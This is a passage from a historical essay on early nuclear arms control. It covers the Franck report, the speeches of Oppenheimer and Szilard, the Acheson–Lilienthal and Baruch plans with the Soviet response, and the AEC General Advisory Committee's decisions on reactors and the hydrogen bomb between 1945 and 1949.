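Wellerstein thinks the censors changed "million" to "thousand" because readers might infer the hydrogen bomb from the larger figure. Neither number fits the bombs of 1945, since a German V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive and the Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen thousand times as powerful.

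The censors also made changes that had nothing to do with technical secrets. They removed the warning that surprise use might easily destroy all chances of an agreement. They covered the comparison with Germany so heavily in ink and typed crosses that Wellerstein could read it only in the original at the National Archives, and he is still not quite certain that one word is "nascent".

The cut to the passage on breeding is more puzzling. In their list of required changes, officials objected only to the word "thorium", and Wellerstein could not establish who removed the rest. The cut made the report look more single-minded. The released text still advised delaying the race to lengthen the American lead if control seemed unlikely, but it no longer showed that the committee wanted the extra years to build a large stockpile. Removing the doubt about Japan's surrender also hid a military judgement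 that many people in 1946 would have thought mistaken.

### Oppenheimer and the "great hope"

Robert Oppenheimer treated the benefits differently when he spoke to the American Philosophical Society on 16 November 1945. In the published speech, *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946), he agreed that power and radiation were "proper enthusiasms". He thought it nearly certain that reactors could supply virtually unlimited power, and did not think demonstration plants were far off. But when people spoke of the great hope of atomic energy, he wanted them to mean peace.

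He gave two reasons why the promise should not distract from the peril. Letting it do so would be dishonest, because no advance in medicine or physics could make up for the devastation of the earth. It would also be impractical, because any working reactor is a potential source of material for weapons, though "not necessarily a convenient one". If the world was arming itself, fear and secrecy would surround much of nuclear physics, and scientists could not keep their peaceful work separate.

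Oppenheimer also disputed the comforting idea that atomic bombs were too expensive to use in large numbers. The United States had spent two billion dollars and dropped two bombs, which suggested a cost of a billion dollars each. He said this figure was about a thousand times too high for a country seriously arming itself, even without new inventions. Each bomb would then cost around a million dollars, and a future war might involve thousands or tens of thousands of them. By the mid-1960s the United States alone had about 30,000 nuclear weapons.

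A colleague had advised Oppenheimer not to dwell on such terrors, in case the public turned against science. He refused because he saw the size of the peril as "our one great hope". Nations had always had good reasons to end war but had never done so. He thought a new threat, common to all of them, might finally persuade them, and that the control of atomic energy could serve as a "pilot plant" for other international agreements. In his version of the argument, the warning states the condition for receiving the benefits, and the fear it causes is also supposed to bring about the greatest benefit, peace. Too much talk of cheap power could weaken that fear.

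But fear can also drive nations to arm. Franck's committee had described this when it imagined a frightened rival striking first. Oppenheimer knew that an agreement would be slow and difficult, and said the first steps would be very modest. But he was too confident when he told his audience that "in a world of atomic weapons wars will cease". Wars have continued, although none since 1945 has involved atomic weapons.

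### Szilard's twenty tons of plutonium

Szilard, unlike Oppenheimer, thought his colleagues had said too little about atomic power. Eight people had testified before he did at the Senate's hearings on atomic energy, and none had mentioned it, which offended his "sense of proportions". In 1947 he discussed it in Spokane, Washington, in a speech called *Atomic Energy, a Source of Power or a Source of Trouble*.

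Like DuBridge, he pointed out that uranium-235 was scarce. In one year before the war, the United States had imported 400 tons of uranium. That would yield about two tons of uranium-235, enough for power stations to generate 1.25 million kilowatts for a year, which was about the average output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power agency, in 1944.

Plutonium offered much more, because breeding could make the supply grow. Szilard asked his audience to suppose that the country made one ton in 1947 and doubled its production every year. It would be making sixteen tons a year by 1951, or by 1959 if each doubling took three years. It could then use up twenty tons annually and generate about 15 million kilowatts, as much electricity as the whole United States had produced before the war. The physics is sound, since fission of twenty tons of plutonium in a year releases heat at a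 rate of roughly 50 million kilowatts, and a steam plant could turn about 30 per cent of that into electricity.

Szilard's wording made clear that the growth was only an assumption. One ton a year was about ten times what the first Hanford pile produced, and breeding was still unproven. Designers of later breeder reactors usually expected doubling to take ten years or more.

Szilard also estimated what atomic power would cost. Even if coal were free, he said, electricity leaving a steam plant would cost about 4.5 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour to cover the building, machinery and staff. Free atomic fuel could do no better, so atomic power would cost more than hydroelectric power. Coal at ten dollars a ton, the price in England, added about 5 mills, for a total of 9.5. Atomic power should easily compete with that. Szilard therefore expected England to want it sooner than the United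 States, and he expected the same of Russia and China, where transport was poor. His comparison assumed that, apart from fuel, an atomic station would cost no more to build and run than a coal-fired one.

Szilard then turned from economics to politics, because plutonium was also the chief ingredient of atomic bombs. At six kilograms each, the twenty tons in his example would make about 3,000 bombs every year. In one typescript of the speech, he ends by asking whether the country could risk having atomic power unless it was safe from bombs, and whether it could be safe from bombs unless it could count on peace.

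These questions make the argument a judgement about risk. Szilard had just explained how a country could have the power without any agreement, but he doubted that it would be worth having.

### If nations fail to agree

Franck and his colleagues were the most explicit about what to do if control looked unlikely. In that case, they wrote, the United States should not bomb Japan and perhaps should not even demonstrate the weapon, because any demonstration would start the arms race. It should let other nations keep guessing while it secretly learned to breed fissile material and built up a stockpile, and then disperse its cities if possible. They also warned that a lead in bombs would require full production in peacetime, which would leave little plutonium for power stations.

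The committee recognised that Congress might not pay for a programme that nobody had seen work, that information might leak, and that secrecy would make other nations more suspicious. It did not know that Fuchs had already told the Soviet Union so much that American silence would not have kept it uncertain.

After the two questions, Szilard's longer typescript estimates the cost of dispersal. Thirty million Americans lived in cities of more than 250,000 people, and another thirty million lived in the surrounding metropolitan areas. Moving thirty to sixty million of them into new, spread-out towns would cost about 20 billion dollars a year for ten years. In a speech on 10 January of the same year, Szilard (1947) had put a tenth of the national income at about 15 billion dollars, so the move would have taken about 13 per cent of national income. He thought the country could afford this without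 an appreciable fall in living standards. But he doubted that dispersal would work for long, because an enemy might explode giant bombs off the Pacific coast and let the wind carry radioactive material across the continent, killing people but leaving buildings intact.

A country could also respond to the failure of control by giving up atomic power, which DuBridge would have thought worthwhile if every country did it. A country that did so alone would gain much less, because others could still make bombs and it would lose a source of both energy and plutonium. Once control has failed, the argument that benefits should wait for control gives no government a strong reason to wait. The United States and the Soviet Union never made the agreement that Franck's committee wanted, but the Shippingport power station still began supplying electricity in December 1957.

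At Spokane, Szilard said that if the world could not reach permanent peace without another world war, most physicists would "pray for an early rather than a late war", since the weapons would only get worse. He did not accept that war was unavoidable. Most of his colleagues believed that only a miracle could prevent it, but Enrico Fermi had once defined a miracle as anything with less than a ten per cent chance of happening. Szilard suggested that there might be a one in ten chance of success and that people should concentrate on that.

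In his January speech he had also pointed out that control might not last even if nations agreed to it. After ten or fifteen years of successful international control, atomic power stations would stand all over the world, many of them in the Soviet Union. A major country could seize those on its own territory, and no United Nations force could stop the Soviet Union or the United States from doing so without a war. The power stations that nations gained under control would thus give them the means to escape it. Szilard concluded that any agreement would be voluntary in practice, and would survive only while each country had much stronger reasons to keep it than to break it.

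## The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal plan: peaceful benefits as an incentive

In 1946 five consultants to the US State Department tried to design a system of atomic control that could cope with a nation seizing the atomic power stations on its own soil, a danger Szilard warned of a year later. In January the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position for the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The committee passed the work to the five consultants, a board chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were executives of a telephone company, the chemical firm Monsanto and General Electric. The board worked for more than seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished on 16 March.

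Franck's committee had expected benefits to follow an agreement, and in November 1945 Oppenheimer had told his audience not to let the benefits distract them from the peril. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the board (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) warned instead that a preoccupation with destruction might blind people to the useful side of atomic energy, and wrote that only safeguards built around its benefits could succeed. Their reasoning was practical, since under their plan the peaceful work would help to catch cheats.

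### Why inspection alone would fail

A common proposal in early 1946 was to outlaw atomic bombs, let each nation run its own mines and reactors, and send inspectors to check for cheating. The board began with this idea, studied it with help from a Manhattan Project technical committee, and unanimously rejected it.

Whether a country wants electricity or bombs, it mines uranium, refines it, and then enriches it or puts it in a reactor. Inspectors would find much the same equipment in either case and would have to judge what the country intended. Other governments would know that they were relying mainly on a promise. Barnard and colleagues thought this would make cheating more likely, since a government that suspects its neighbour of secretly making bombs has a strong reason to make some itself.

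Thorough inspection would also be very intrusive. A diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank as well as read the meters, and they would need to know where the country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

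The inspectors would also know too little. They could not look for a device if they had never heard of the principle behind it, and without doing their own research they would soon fall behind the people they were watching. But few able scientists would want a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. The board thought the job might attract the kind of man who had once joined the squads that enforced Prohibition.

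Later experience partly supports this argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks civil nuclear plants worldwide with only a few hundred inspectors, helped by seals, cameras and detailed records of nuclear material. But in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium while the agency's inspectors visited its declared reactors and found nothing wrong.

### The Atomic Development Authority

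The board proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Nations and companies could do the safer work, mostly under licence.

The monopoly was meant to make cheating easy to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine that belongs to anyone else is a violation, and inspectors do not have to work out whether its owner plans to use the ore for peaceful purposes. The same applies to a separation plant or a plutonium pile.

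This works only because few materials need watching. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can't do so by itself, but a country with a fair amount of uranium could use that uranium to turn thorium into bomb material. The Authority would therefore control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped its control. The board also contradicted a report that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay.

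The Acheson–Lilienthal report was less reliable about fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. The board wrote that people might never learn to create the necessary conditions on earth, but the United States did so in a bomb test in November 1952. This mistake matters little to the plan, because a thermonuclear bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. The board's mistake about uranium was more serious. It expected rich deposits only in fairly limited areas, but in the 1950s prospectors found them in many more places, which would have given the Authority much more ground to watch.

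The Acheson–Lilienthal plan classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could solve with small changes, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and making it into a weapon.

| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Every route to a bomb begins here |
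| Enriching uranium-235 | The Authority | Produces bomb material |
| Running plutonium reactors and extracting the plutonium | The Authority | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It had to learn of new dangers before anyone else |
| Using radioisotopes as tracers | Anyone | No use in bombs |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence | They hold too little material and make too little more |
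| Running power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts on denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence and some supervision | Turning stolen fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years |

The board admitted that the power reactors were a marginal case, and they would depend on the Authority for fuel. Barnard and colleagues estimated that for every kilowatt these reactors produced, the Authority would produce about one more in the dangerous reactors that made the fuel, because making a gram of plutonium releases roughly as much heat as consuming it later. Around half of all atomic power would therefore come from international plants, which could deliver it to the host country as electricity or steam. Nations might bid for the licensed reactors, and those with expensive coal would presumably bid the most.

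### Denaturing and the correction of 9 April

Licensed power reactors would be safe only if fissile material could be denatured, meaning diluted so that it would work in reactors but not in bombs. Franck's committee had mentioned this kind of dilution. The added substance has to be another isotope of the same element, so that ordinary chemistry cannot remove it. The board wrote that no known method could make an effective bomb from denatured material without first removing the added isotope, which would take a smaller but still difficult version of the plants at Oak Ridge.

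The State Department published the report on 28 March, but soon had to correct the impression that denaturing made atomic energy safe. General Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Bethe, Seaborg and Oppenheimer, and their statement came out on 9 April in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, but said that nobody should count on even one year's delay if a country might already have such plants. They also conceded that in some cases denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but not prevent it.

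In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period written with artificial intelligence in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) go further and say that denaturing is not technically possible. This is right about plutonium but too sweeping about uranium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the heavier isotopes that could denature it. But uranium that is less than a fifth uranium-235 is useless for a practical bomb, and most nuclear power stations today run on uranium with a much smaller share than that.

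Diluting uranium has its own drawback, because the obvious isotope to add is uranium-238, the raw material for plutonium. The board wanted licensed power reactors to contain no extra uranium that could become plutonium, but denatured uranium-235 would bring some in with the fuel.

### Plants that a nation could seize

The Authority's own plants would make material fit for bombs, and Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the Authority could not defend them. A United Nations guard would be "little more than a token" against the country around it. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a country that seized those on its own territory would gain no great lead. Other governments would know at once what the seizure meant. The seizing country would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, and in that time the others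 could take over the plants on their own territory and make bombs too.

The plan's protection against a government determined to build atomic bombs was therefore a year's notice of an arms race in which the major powers would start roughly level. To create that balance, the Authority would have had to build plutonium plants in the Soviet Union and elsewhere, because in 1946 all the large ones were in the United States.

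If the world had given up atomic power, there would have been no such plants to seize. The board considered whether nations should abandon the subject altogether, and rejected the idea because it believed nobody can suppress the desire to know. This is a good argument against banning research, but a weaker one for building large reactors. Franck's proposal to ration uranium ore would have allowed research and the production of radioisotopes without plants on the scale of Hanford.

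### What the benefits were for

Barnard and colleagues hoped that peaceful work would attract good staff. An engineer who would never join a police force might join an organisation that designed power reactors and searched for ore. The airlines had similarly attracted able young people by offering them a part in a growing industry.

Peaceful work would also keep the inspectors as well informed as the operators. People who built reactors would know how someone might misuse one. The Authority would send them to licensed power stations mainly to give engineering advice, and the board expected them to notice more than ordinary inspectors would. The Authority could also make its own operations easier to check by choosing designs that made nuclear material easier to track, or by not mining ore deposits that were hard to monitor.

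Neither of these purposes requires cheap electricity. The Authority only needed enough interesting work to occupy good scientists, and in 1946 there was plenty.

The value of the benefits would matter much more in persuading nations to join, but the board said least about it. It argued that nations would not feel they were giving up too much for security if they kept control of research, radioisotopes and part of the power industry. On this view, a nation joins mainly to be safe from surprise attack, and the benefits reduce what it has to give up.

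But the same benefits give a nation a reason to stay out. The board wrote that the military and economic value of atomic energy gave other countries an "overwhelming" incentive to continue their own developments. A government that cares about the benefits will join only if it expects to get more of them as a member than it could alone.

The plan relied heavily on peaceful benefits, but the report promised little. Its forecasts came from an unpublished survey that Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer had prepared for the Interim Committee. The four scientists saw no serious fuel shortage, even if atomic plants supplied as much power as the whole world consumed, and they expected demonstration plants within a few years. But they thought atomic power would mostly supplement coal and oil and would take a long time to fit into the economy. They found no scientific basis for atomic cars or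 aircraft. They thought research with radiation and radioisotopes would probably be worth more than the power, and they would not be astonished if the greatest benefit turned out to be a treatment for cancer or a better understanding of living things. The board added that some of the benefits might prove illusory.

Under the plan, a government would give up its right to mine uranium and build large reactors long before it received much electricity in return. Nations could have tracers and small research reactors almost at once, but they would have to wait several years for licensed power reactors while the Authority made the fuel.

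### The stages and Baruch's changes

The board left most of the timetable to the negotiators, but it insisted that control of raw materials come first. Acheson's committee expected the Authority to take over production plants next and explosives last. The United States would disclose its secrets in a similar order, starting with enough theory for the UN delegates to understand the proposals. It would hand over most of the remaining science when the Authority came into being, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. The committee estimated that the first disclosure would shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by at most a year. It also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

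President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States in the negotiations, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals and made his own.

Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, its research and its duty to promote peaceful uses. His most important change was to make punishment central. He wanted penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant, and he wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

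Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over industry. The board had wanted the Authority to run all uranium and thorium mines and refineries, whereas Baruch spoke of "managerial control or ownership" and left open how the Authority would control different kinds of deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that he shifted mining and refining to private companies, which is a stronger claim than his wording supports. They also criticise him for wanting an early survey of Soviet uranium, but the board had already made raw materials the Authority's first task.

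Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards to bargain with, its uranium and the secrecy of its research. With this order, the United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to continue. Americans were reassured that they would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway, but that same advantage made the plan unattractive to the Soviet Union.

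Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the argument over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious penalty would be war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. The Soviet government still cared about the veto because the United States and its allies dominated the council.

The plan was still revolutionary, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005), because the only country with atomic bombs was offering to give them up. But Baruch said much more about fear and punishment than about what anyone would gain. The Spectator (1946) remarked that there had been room for just one more great speech on the horrors of the bomb and the magnificent prospects of peaceful use. It called for a truce to such speeches and a close factual study of both subjects.

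### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a treaty that put disarmament first. Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed an outright ban. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, governments would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. Two UN committees would exchange scientific information and watch over the agreement, and the veto would remain.

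The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that at a private meeting in July Gromyko denied that his treaty relied only on nations to punish violations, since the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. Lilienthal's board agreed that inspection was not enough, but concluded that nations must give up their dangerous plants. Gromyko's treaty would have let nations keep the plants if they promised not to misuse them.

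In February 1947 he told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed at a monopoly of atomic energy production (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He said a full system of control would take a long time to work out, and he saw no reason to delay a ban until it was ready, since nations had already agreed to prohibit poison gas. The gas agreement was a poor precedent, because the 1925 treaty prohibited only use in war, and countries went on making the gas.

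The complaint about monopoly was stronger. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be in reality "probably… American". American control would have affected the benefits as well as the weapons. The Authority would lease the fuel for licensed power stations, and its other members could always outvote the Soviet Union, so it might have been able to cut off part of the country's electricity.

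The majority of the UN commission replied that a ban would work only as part of a wider treaty with an all-embracing system of control, a finding quoted in Gromyko's telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center, 1946). The United States wanted inspectors in the Soviet Union before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone before it accepted a full system of control.

The Soviet position moved a little, as the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification itself. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system. Holloway does not take this as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement.

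On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention was enough to stop it. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

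### Could the benefits have moved a government?

The peaceful benefits almost certainly could not have moved Stalin, who had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many reasons for failure that better diplomacy would probably not have helped. They also note that the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear.

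Szilard's cost figures allow a rough estimate of what atomic power could have been worth to the Soviet Union. Even where coal was as expensive as in England, free atomic fuel could save at most about 5 mills per kilowatt-hour. The Soviet Union generated about 50 billion kilowatt-hours in 1946, so replacing all its power plants with atomic stations at no extra cost would have saved at most about 250 million dollars a year. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, estimates that the Soviet bomb programme cost more than the American one, which came to about two billion dollars. Stalin was thus prepared to spend more on the bomb than atomic power could have saved him in eight years at the 1946 level of output. The savings would have grown with the demand for electricity, but in 1946 nobody had yet built a power reactor.

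The United States had even less to gain, since its coal was cheap. It also wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent while its conventional forces were shrinking and Soviet troops remained in Europe. Britain had expensive coal and voted for the plan, but in January 1947, within days of the vote, a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

The historian Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. That possibility depends on a change of Soviet leadership rather than on how much the government wanted atomic power.

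The best evidence that the benefits mattered to governments comes from the 1950s. The Soviet Union was sceptical when Eisenhower proposed an international agency for peaceful atomic energy in 1953, but it eventually joined the negotiations, partly because it hoped for scientific collaboration and did not want the United States to dominate the field. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which it helped to found in 1957, let the Soviet Union keep its bombs, uranium mines and plutonium plants.

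## The General Advisory Committee's choice between bombs and power

The AEC took over the Manhattan Project's plants on 1 January 1947, two days after the UN commission voted on Baruch's proposals. With no agreement on control in sight, the United States had to divide its uranium-235 and plutonium between bombs and reactors, and few people understood either. The AEC relied heavily on its General Advisory Committee. Its members included Oppenheimer and DuBridge, who both put preventing atomic war ahead of cheap power in their public speeches. Over the next five years they and their colleagues advised the government to build more fission bombs, discouraged it from promising cheap power, and tried to stop the hydrogen bomb.

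### How the committee worked

The committee described its work in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952), published when the terms of three members were about to end. The law required the committee to meet at least four times a year but did not specify how it should work. It had held thirty regular meetings in five and a half years, each lasting two or three days. After each one the chairman sent the AEC a letter of advice, usually highly secret. The committee had no staff except a part-time secretary, and it depended on the AEC for information and most of the questions it discussed. The members tried to agree on everything and nearly always did.

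Buckley and colleagues admitted that these habits often left them "rather remote from the realities" of decisions. But the committee had great influence in 1947. Every member had worked on the wartime programme, unlike most of the AEC's five commissioners. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history of the period (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), judges that the committee's opinions that March were "almost overriding". The 1952 account also says that the committee had not sought direct connections with other parts of the government. But Conant chaired the Pentagon's committee on atomic energy and Oppenheimer sat on it, so both advisers already knew a good deal about what the armed forces wanted.

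### Weapons first

The committee first debated its priorities on 2 February 1947. Robert Bacher, the only physicist among the commissioners, told the members how many bombs the country had, and they closed their notebooks while he spoke. The country had ended 1946 with only about nine, none of them assembled for use.

Walter Zinn, who ran the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, had written a report on reactors for the meeting. He estimated the six then under development would cost 30 million dollars and hold 280 kilograms of uranium-235. They would use up about 34 kilograms a year and might make 14 kilograms of new fissile material. The Hiroshima bomb had contained about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, so the reactors would have tied up enough for five or six such bombs. Zinn thought only breeder reactors offered any hope of atomic power, because the known stocks of ore seemed barely large enough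 for a modest number of weapons.

Oppenheimer did not want to put reactors second to weapons. He saw an extraordinary opportunity to make the public think of atomic energy as a promise of peace, and thought that a top-priority effort might produce some power in a year or two. Fermi had similar hopes but considered the international situation too dangerous. He wanted more plutonium, tests of existing bombs and work on a thermonuclear weapon. Most of the others agreed with Fermi, out of "a sense of duty, not enthusiasm", according to Hewlett and Duncan, and Oppenheimer gave way. The committee made it its first aim to revive Los Alamos and speed up weapons research, especially on the thermonuclear designs it would oppose in 1949.

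When the members met again on 28–30 March, plutonium production was in trouble. The graphite in the Hanford reactors was swelling and bending the tubes that held the uranium. Operators had shut down one of the three reactors and were running the other two at reduced power. The chemical plants recovered the plutonium but sent the leftover uranium into waste tanks, although uranium ore was scarce. After weapons, the committee therefore ranked a new chemical process that would save the uranium, then new reactors for Hanford. It ranked research on breeders lower and wanted the AEC to suspend work on a gas-cooled power reactor that the chemist Farrington Daniels was designing at Oak Ridge.

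On 16 April Truman approved a plan for the year that limited the use of fissile material outside weapons to essential research meant to help improve the production of materials and weapons. In July the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) stated openly that this production had received "principal attention". Production took about 70 per cent of construction spending and 80 per cent of operating spending, according to the Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948). This spending could in principle have served reactors too, but the April plan allowed them very little of the material.

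### Reactors in second place

Daniels kept working on his design through the summer of 1947. He conceded that further study would produce a better reactor, but thought building this one was the quickest way to learn. Inside the committee, Seaborg similarly argued that the best way to find the problems of a high-temperature power reactor was to build one. In October the committee decided against Daniels's reactor because it would only demonstrate the obvious fact that atomic energy could generate electricity.

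The committee did support Zinn's breeder, the reactor that generated electricity in Idaho in December 1951. The project would cost 2.6 million dollars and take 40 kilograms of uranium-235 from the weapons stockpile, nearly as much as the Hiroshima bomb contained, but the advisers thought they would learn something from it.

They were also more supportive of the other peaceful uses. They urged the AEC to send radioisotopes to foreign scientists, which it agreed to do in August 1947 by four votes to one. In October they asked for $10 million to $30 million for research, mostly in universities, partly to give the public tangible evidence that atomic energy had peaceful uses. The AEC's director of research had only $10 million for that fiscal year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, a chapter of the same official history.

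Scientists, like uranium, were scarce, so the committee wanted to gather them in one central laboratory. In December 1947 the AEC moved reactor development from Oak Ridge to Argonne. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said bitterly that the move would delay reactors by two years. By July 1948 the plan had collapsed, partly because Zinn refused to judge other laboratories' projects.

On 5 June 1948 Oppenheimer told the commissioners on the committee's behalf, "We despair of progress in the reactor program." He blamed the way the AEC had organised the work. Bacher blamed technical difficulties, but he also thought that weapons and fissile material production, which the committee itself had asked the AEC to prioritise, had taken people who might otherwise have worked on reactors.

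The programme the AEC approved in November 1948 consisted of two breeders, a reactor for testing materials and a reactor for a submarine. None was meant to supply electricity commercially. The advisers accepted the plan without enthusiasm and complained that a separate safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller had exaggerated the consequences of an accident and perhaps slowed the work. They also thought one naval project was enough for the time being. The naval programme later produced Shippingport.

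### How gloomy to be in public

In its report to Congress of 22 July 1947, the AEC called large-scale power "a major, if long term, goal". It expected to solve the technical problems but declined to say when. Six days later Oppenheimer pressed the commissioners to issue "a realistic evaluation of atomic power". Businessmen, public figures and even eminent physicists seemed to think economical atomic power was close. DuBridge warned that scientists were beginning to blame the AEC for the delay.

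The committee worked through lunch on a draft and gave it to the commissioners on 29 July. The draft said natural uranium did not look promising as an adequate fuel, and separating enough uranium-235 would cost too much. That left breeder reactors, which would need about ten years of research. Even if that succeeded, it would take decades to accumulate enough fuel for a large power industry.

Hewlett and Duncan write that the draft struck the commissioners "like a sledge hammer". Lewis Strauss, then a commissioner, doubted that Congress would ever give the AEC enough money after reading it. Sumner Pike had spent the morning at the Pentagon, where a board reviewing the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to consider military control of all fissile material after production. He thought this was the wrong time to demolish hopes for peaceful uses. David Lilienthal, now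 the AEC's chairman, could hardly believe the forecast. The promise of power was helping to keep the programme out of military hands, and he feared that publishing the forecast might finish off "the rather fragile life of civilian direction".

Conant and Oppenheimer were willing to change the wording but not the central claim. The commissioners got a paragraph on the benefits of radioisotopes, and they also gained two months to think.

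In August Fermi and the metallurgist Cyril Smith softened the passage on natural uranium to say that a power reactor using it was conceivable, though wasteful of fuel. The change was wise, since Britain's Calder Hall power station ran on natural uranium from 1956. An AEC press officer objected that talk of raw materials might start a worldwide scramble for ore, and that the government had never publicly mentioned breeding. Szilard, however, explained breeding to an audience in Spokane that same year. The officer also imagined the headline "Atomic Advisers Promise Power In Ten Years".

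General Kenneth Nichols, a member of the committee that represented the armed forces at the AEC, wanted the statement published, with its gloomy forecast about electricity. He thought it would answer European complaints that the United States was withholding a source of power, and might encourage European countries to sell it uranium. That uranium could help supply the bomb programme.

The committee adopted a five-page version on 23 November. It expected two experimental reactors to produce some power within two or three years, but not economically. Because the engineering problems of breeding were enormous, the committee thought finding more ore was more promising. Without breeding, atomic power would compete only where other power was expensive, unless uranium concentrate fell well below 100 dollars a pound. Even under the most favourable circumstances, the members did not see how nuclear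 fuel could replace "any considerable portion" of the world's existing power supply within twenty years, and they were right.

The AEC printed the statement in its fourth report to Congress, in July 1948. Truman said that every thoughtful person should become familiar with the report (Truman Library, 1948). Time (1948) noted that the report revealed little about the three new weapons the United States had tested at Eniwetok that spring, and that most of it dealt with peacetime uses. Most of the AEC's money, however, went into production.

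### The hydrogen bomb report of October 1949

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the AEC asked the committee whether it was doing enough for the country's defence. In particular, it asked whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super", which would use a fission bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Eight members met on 29 and 30 October. Seaborg was in Europe, but had written that, reluctantly, he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

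Before it turned to the super, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for a larger fission programme. It was not satisfied with the production of fissile material, and wanted the AEC to give high priority to studying new separation plants, new reactors and the use of low-grade ore, and not to reject projects because they were expensive. It recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also wanted reactors that would supply neutrons for several purposes, including making tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for "boosters", fission bombs that use a small amount of fusion to increase their power.

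The members thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the super within five years. Once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they wanted by adding deuterium, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the bomb. The committee estimated that the super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. These figures fit the usual rule for blast, in which the radius of damage grows with the cube root of the energy, and the area with the square of the radius. A thousandfold increase in energy therefore gives 1,000^(2/3), or 100 times the area. Because a very large bomb wastes energy on places it has already destroyed, the committee could not say whether the super would be cheaper than fission bombs for the same damage.

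All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they gave their reasons in two separate annexes.

| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley, Oppenheimer | Fermi, Rabi |
| Main objection | The dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" | The weapon is "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
| Proposal | The United States should never build it | The President should call it wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it |
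| If the Soviet Union built one anyway | American work would not deter it, and fission bombs could retaliate comparably | A test could probably be detected, and fission bombs would be adequate for retaliation |

The majority also hoped that American restraint would set an example and put some limit on total war. The main report describes the minority's commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and other countries could detect the test.

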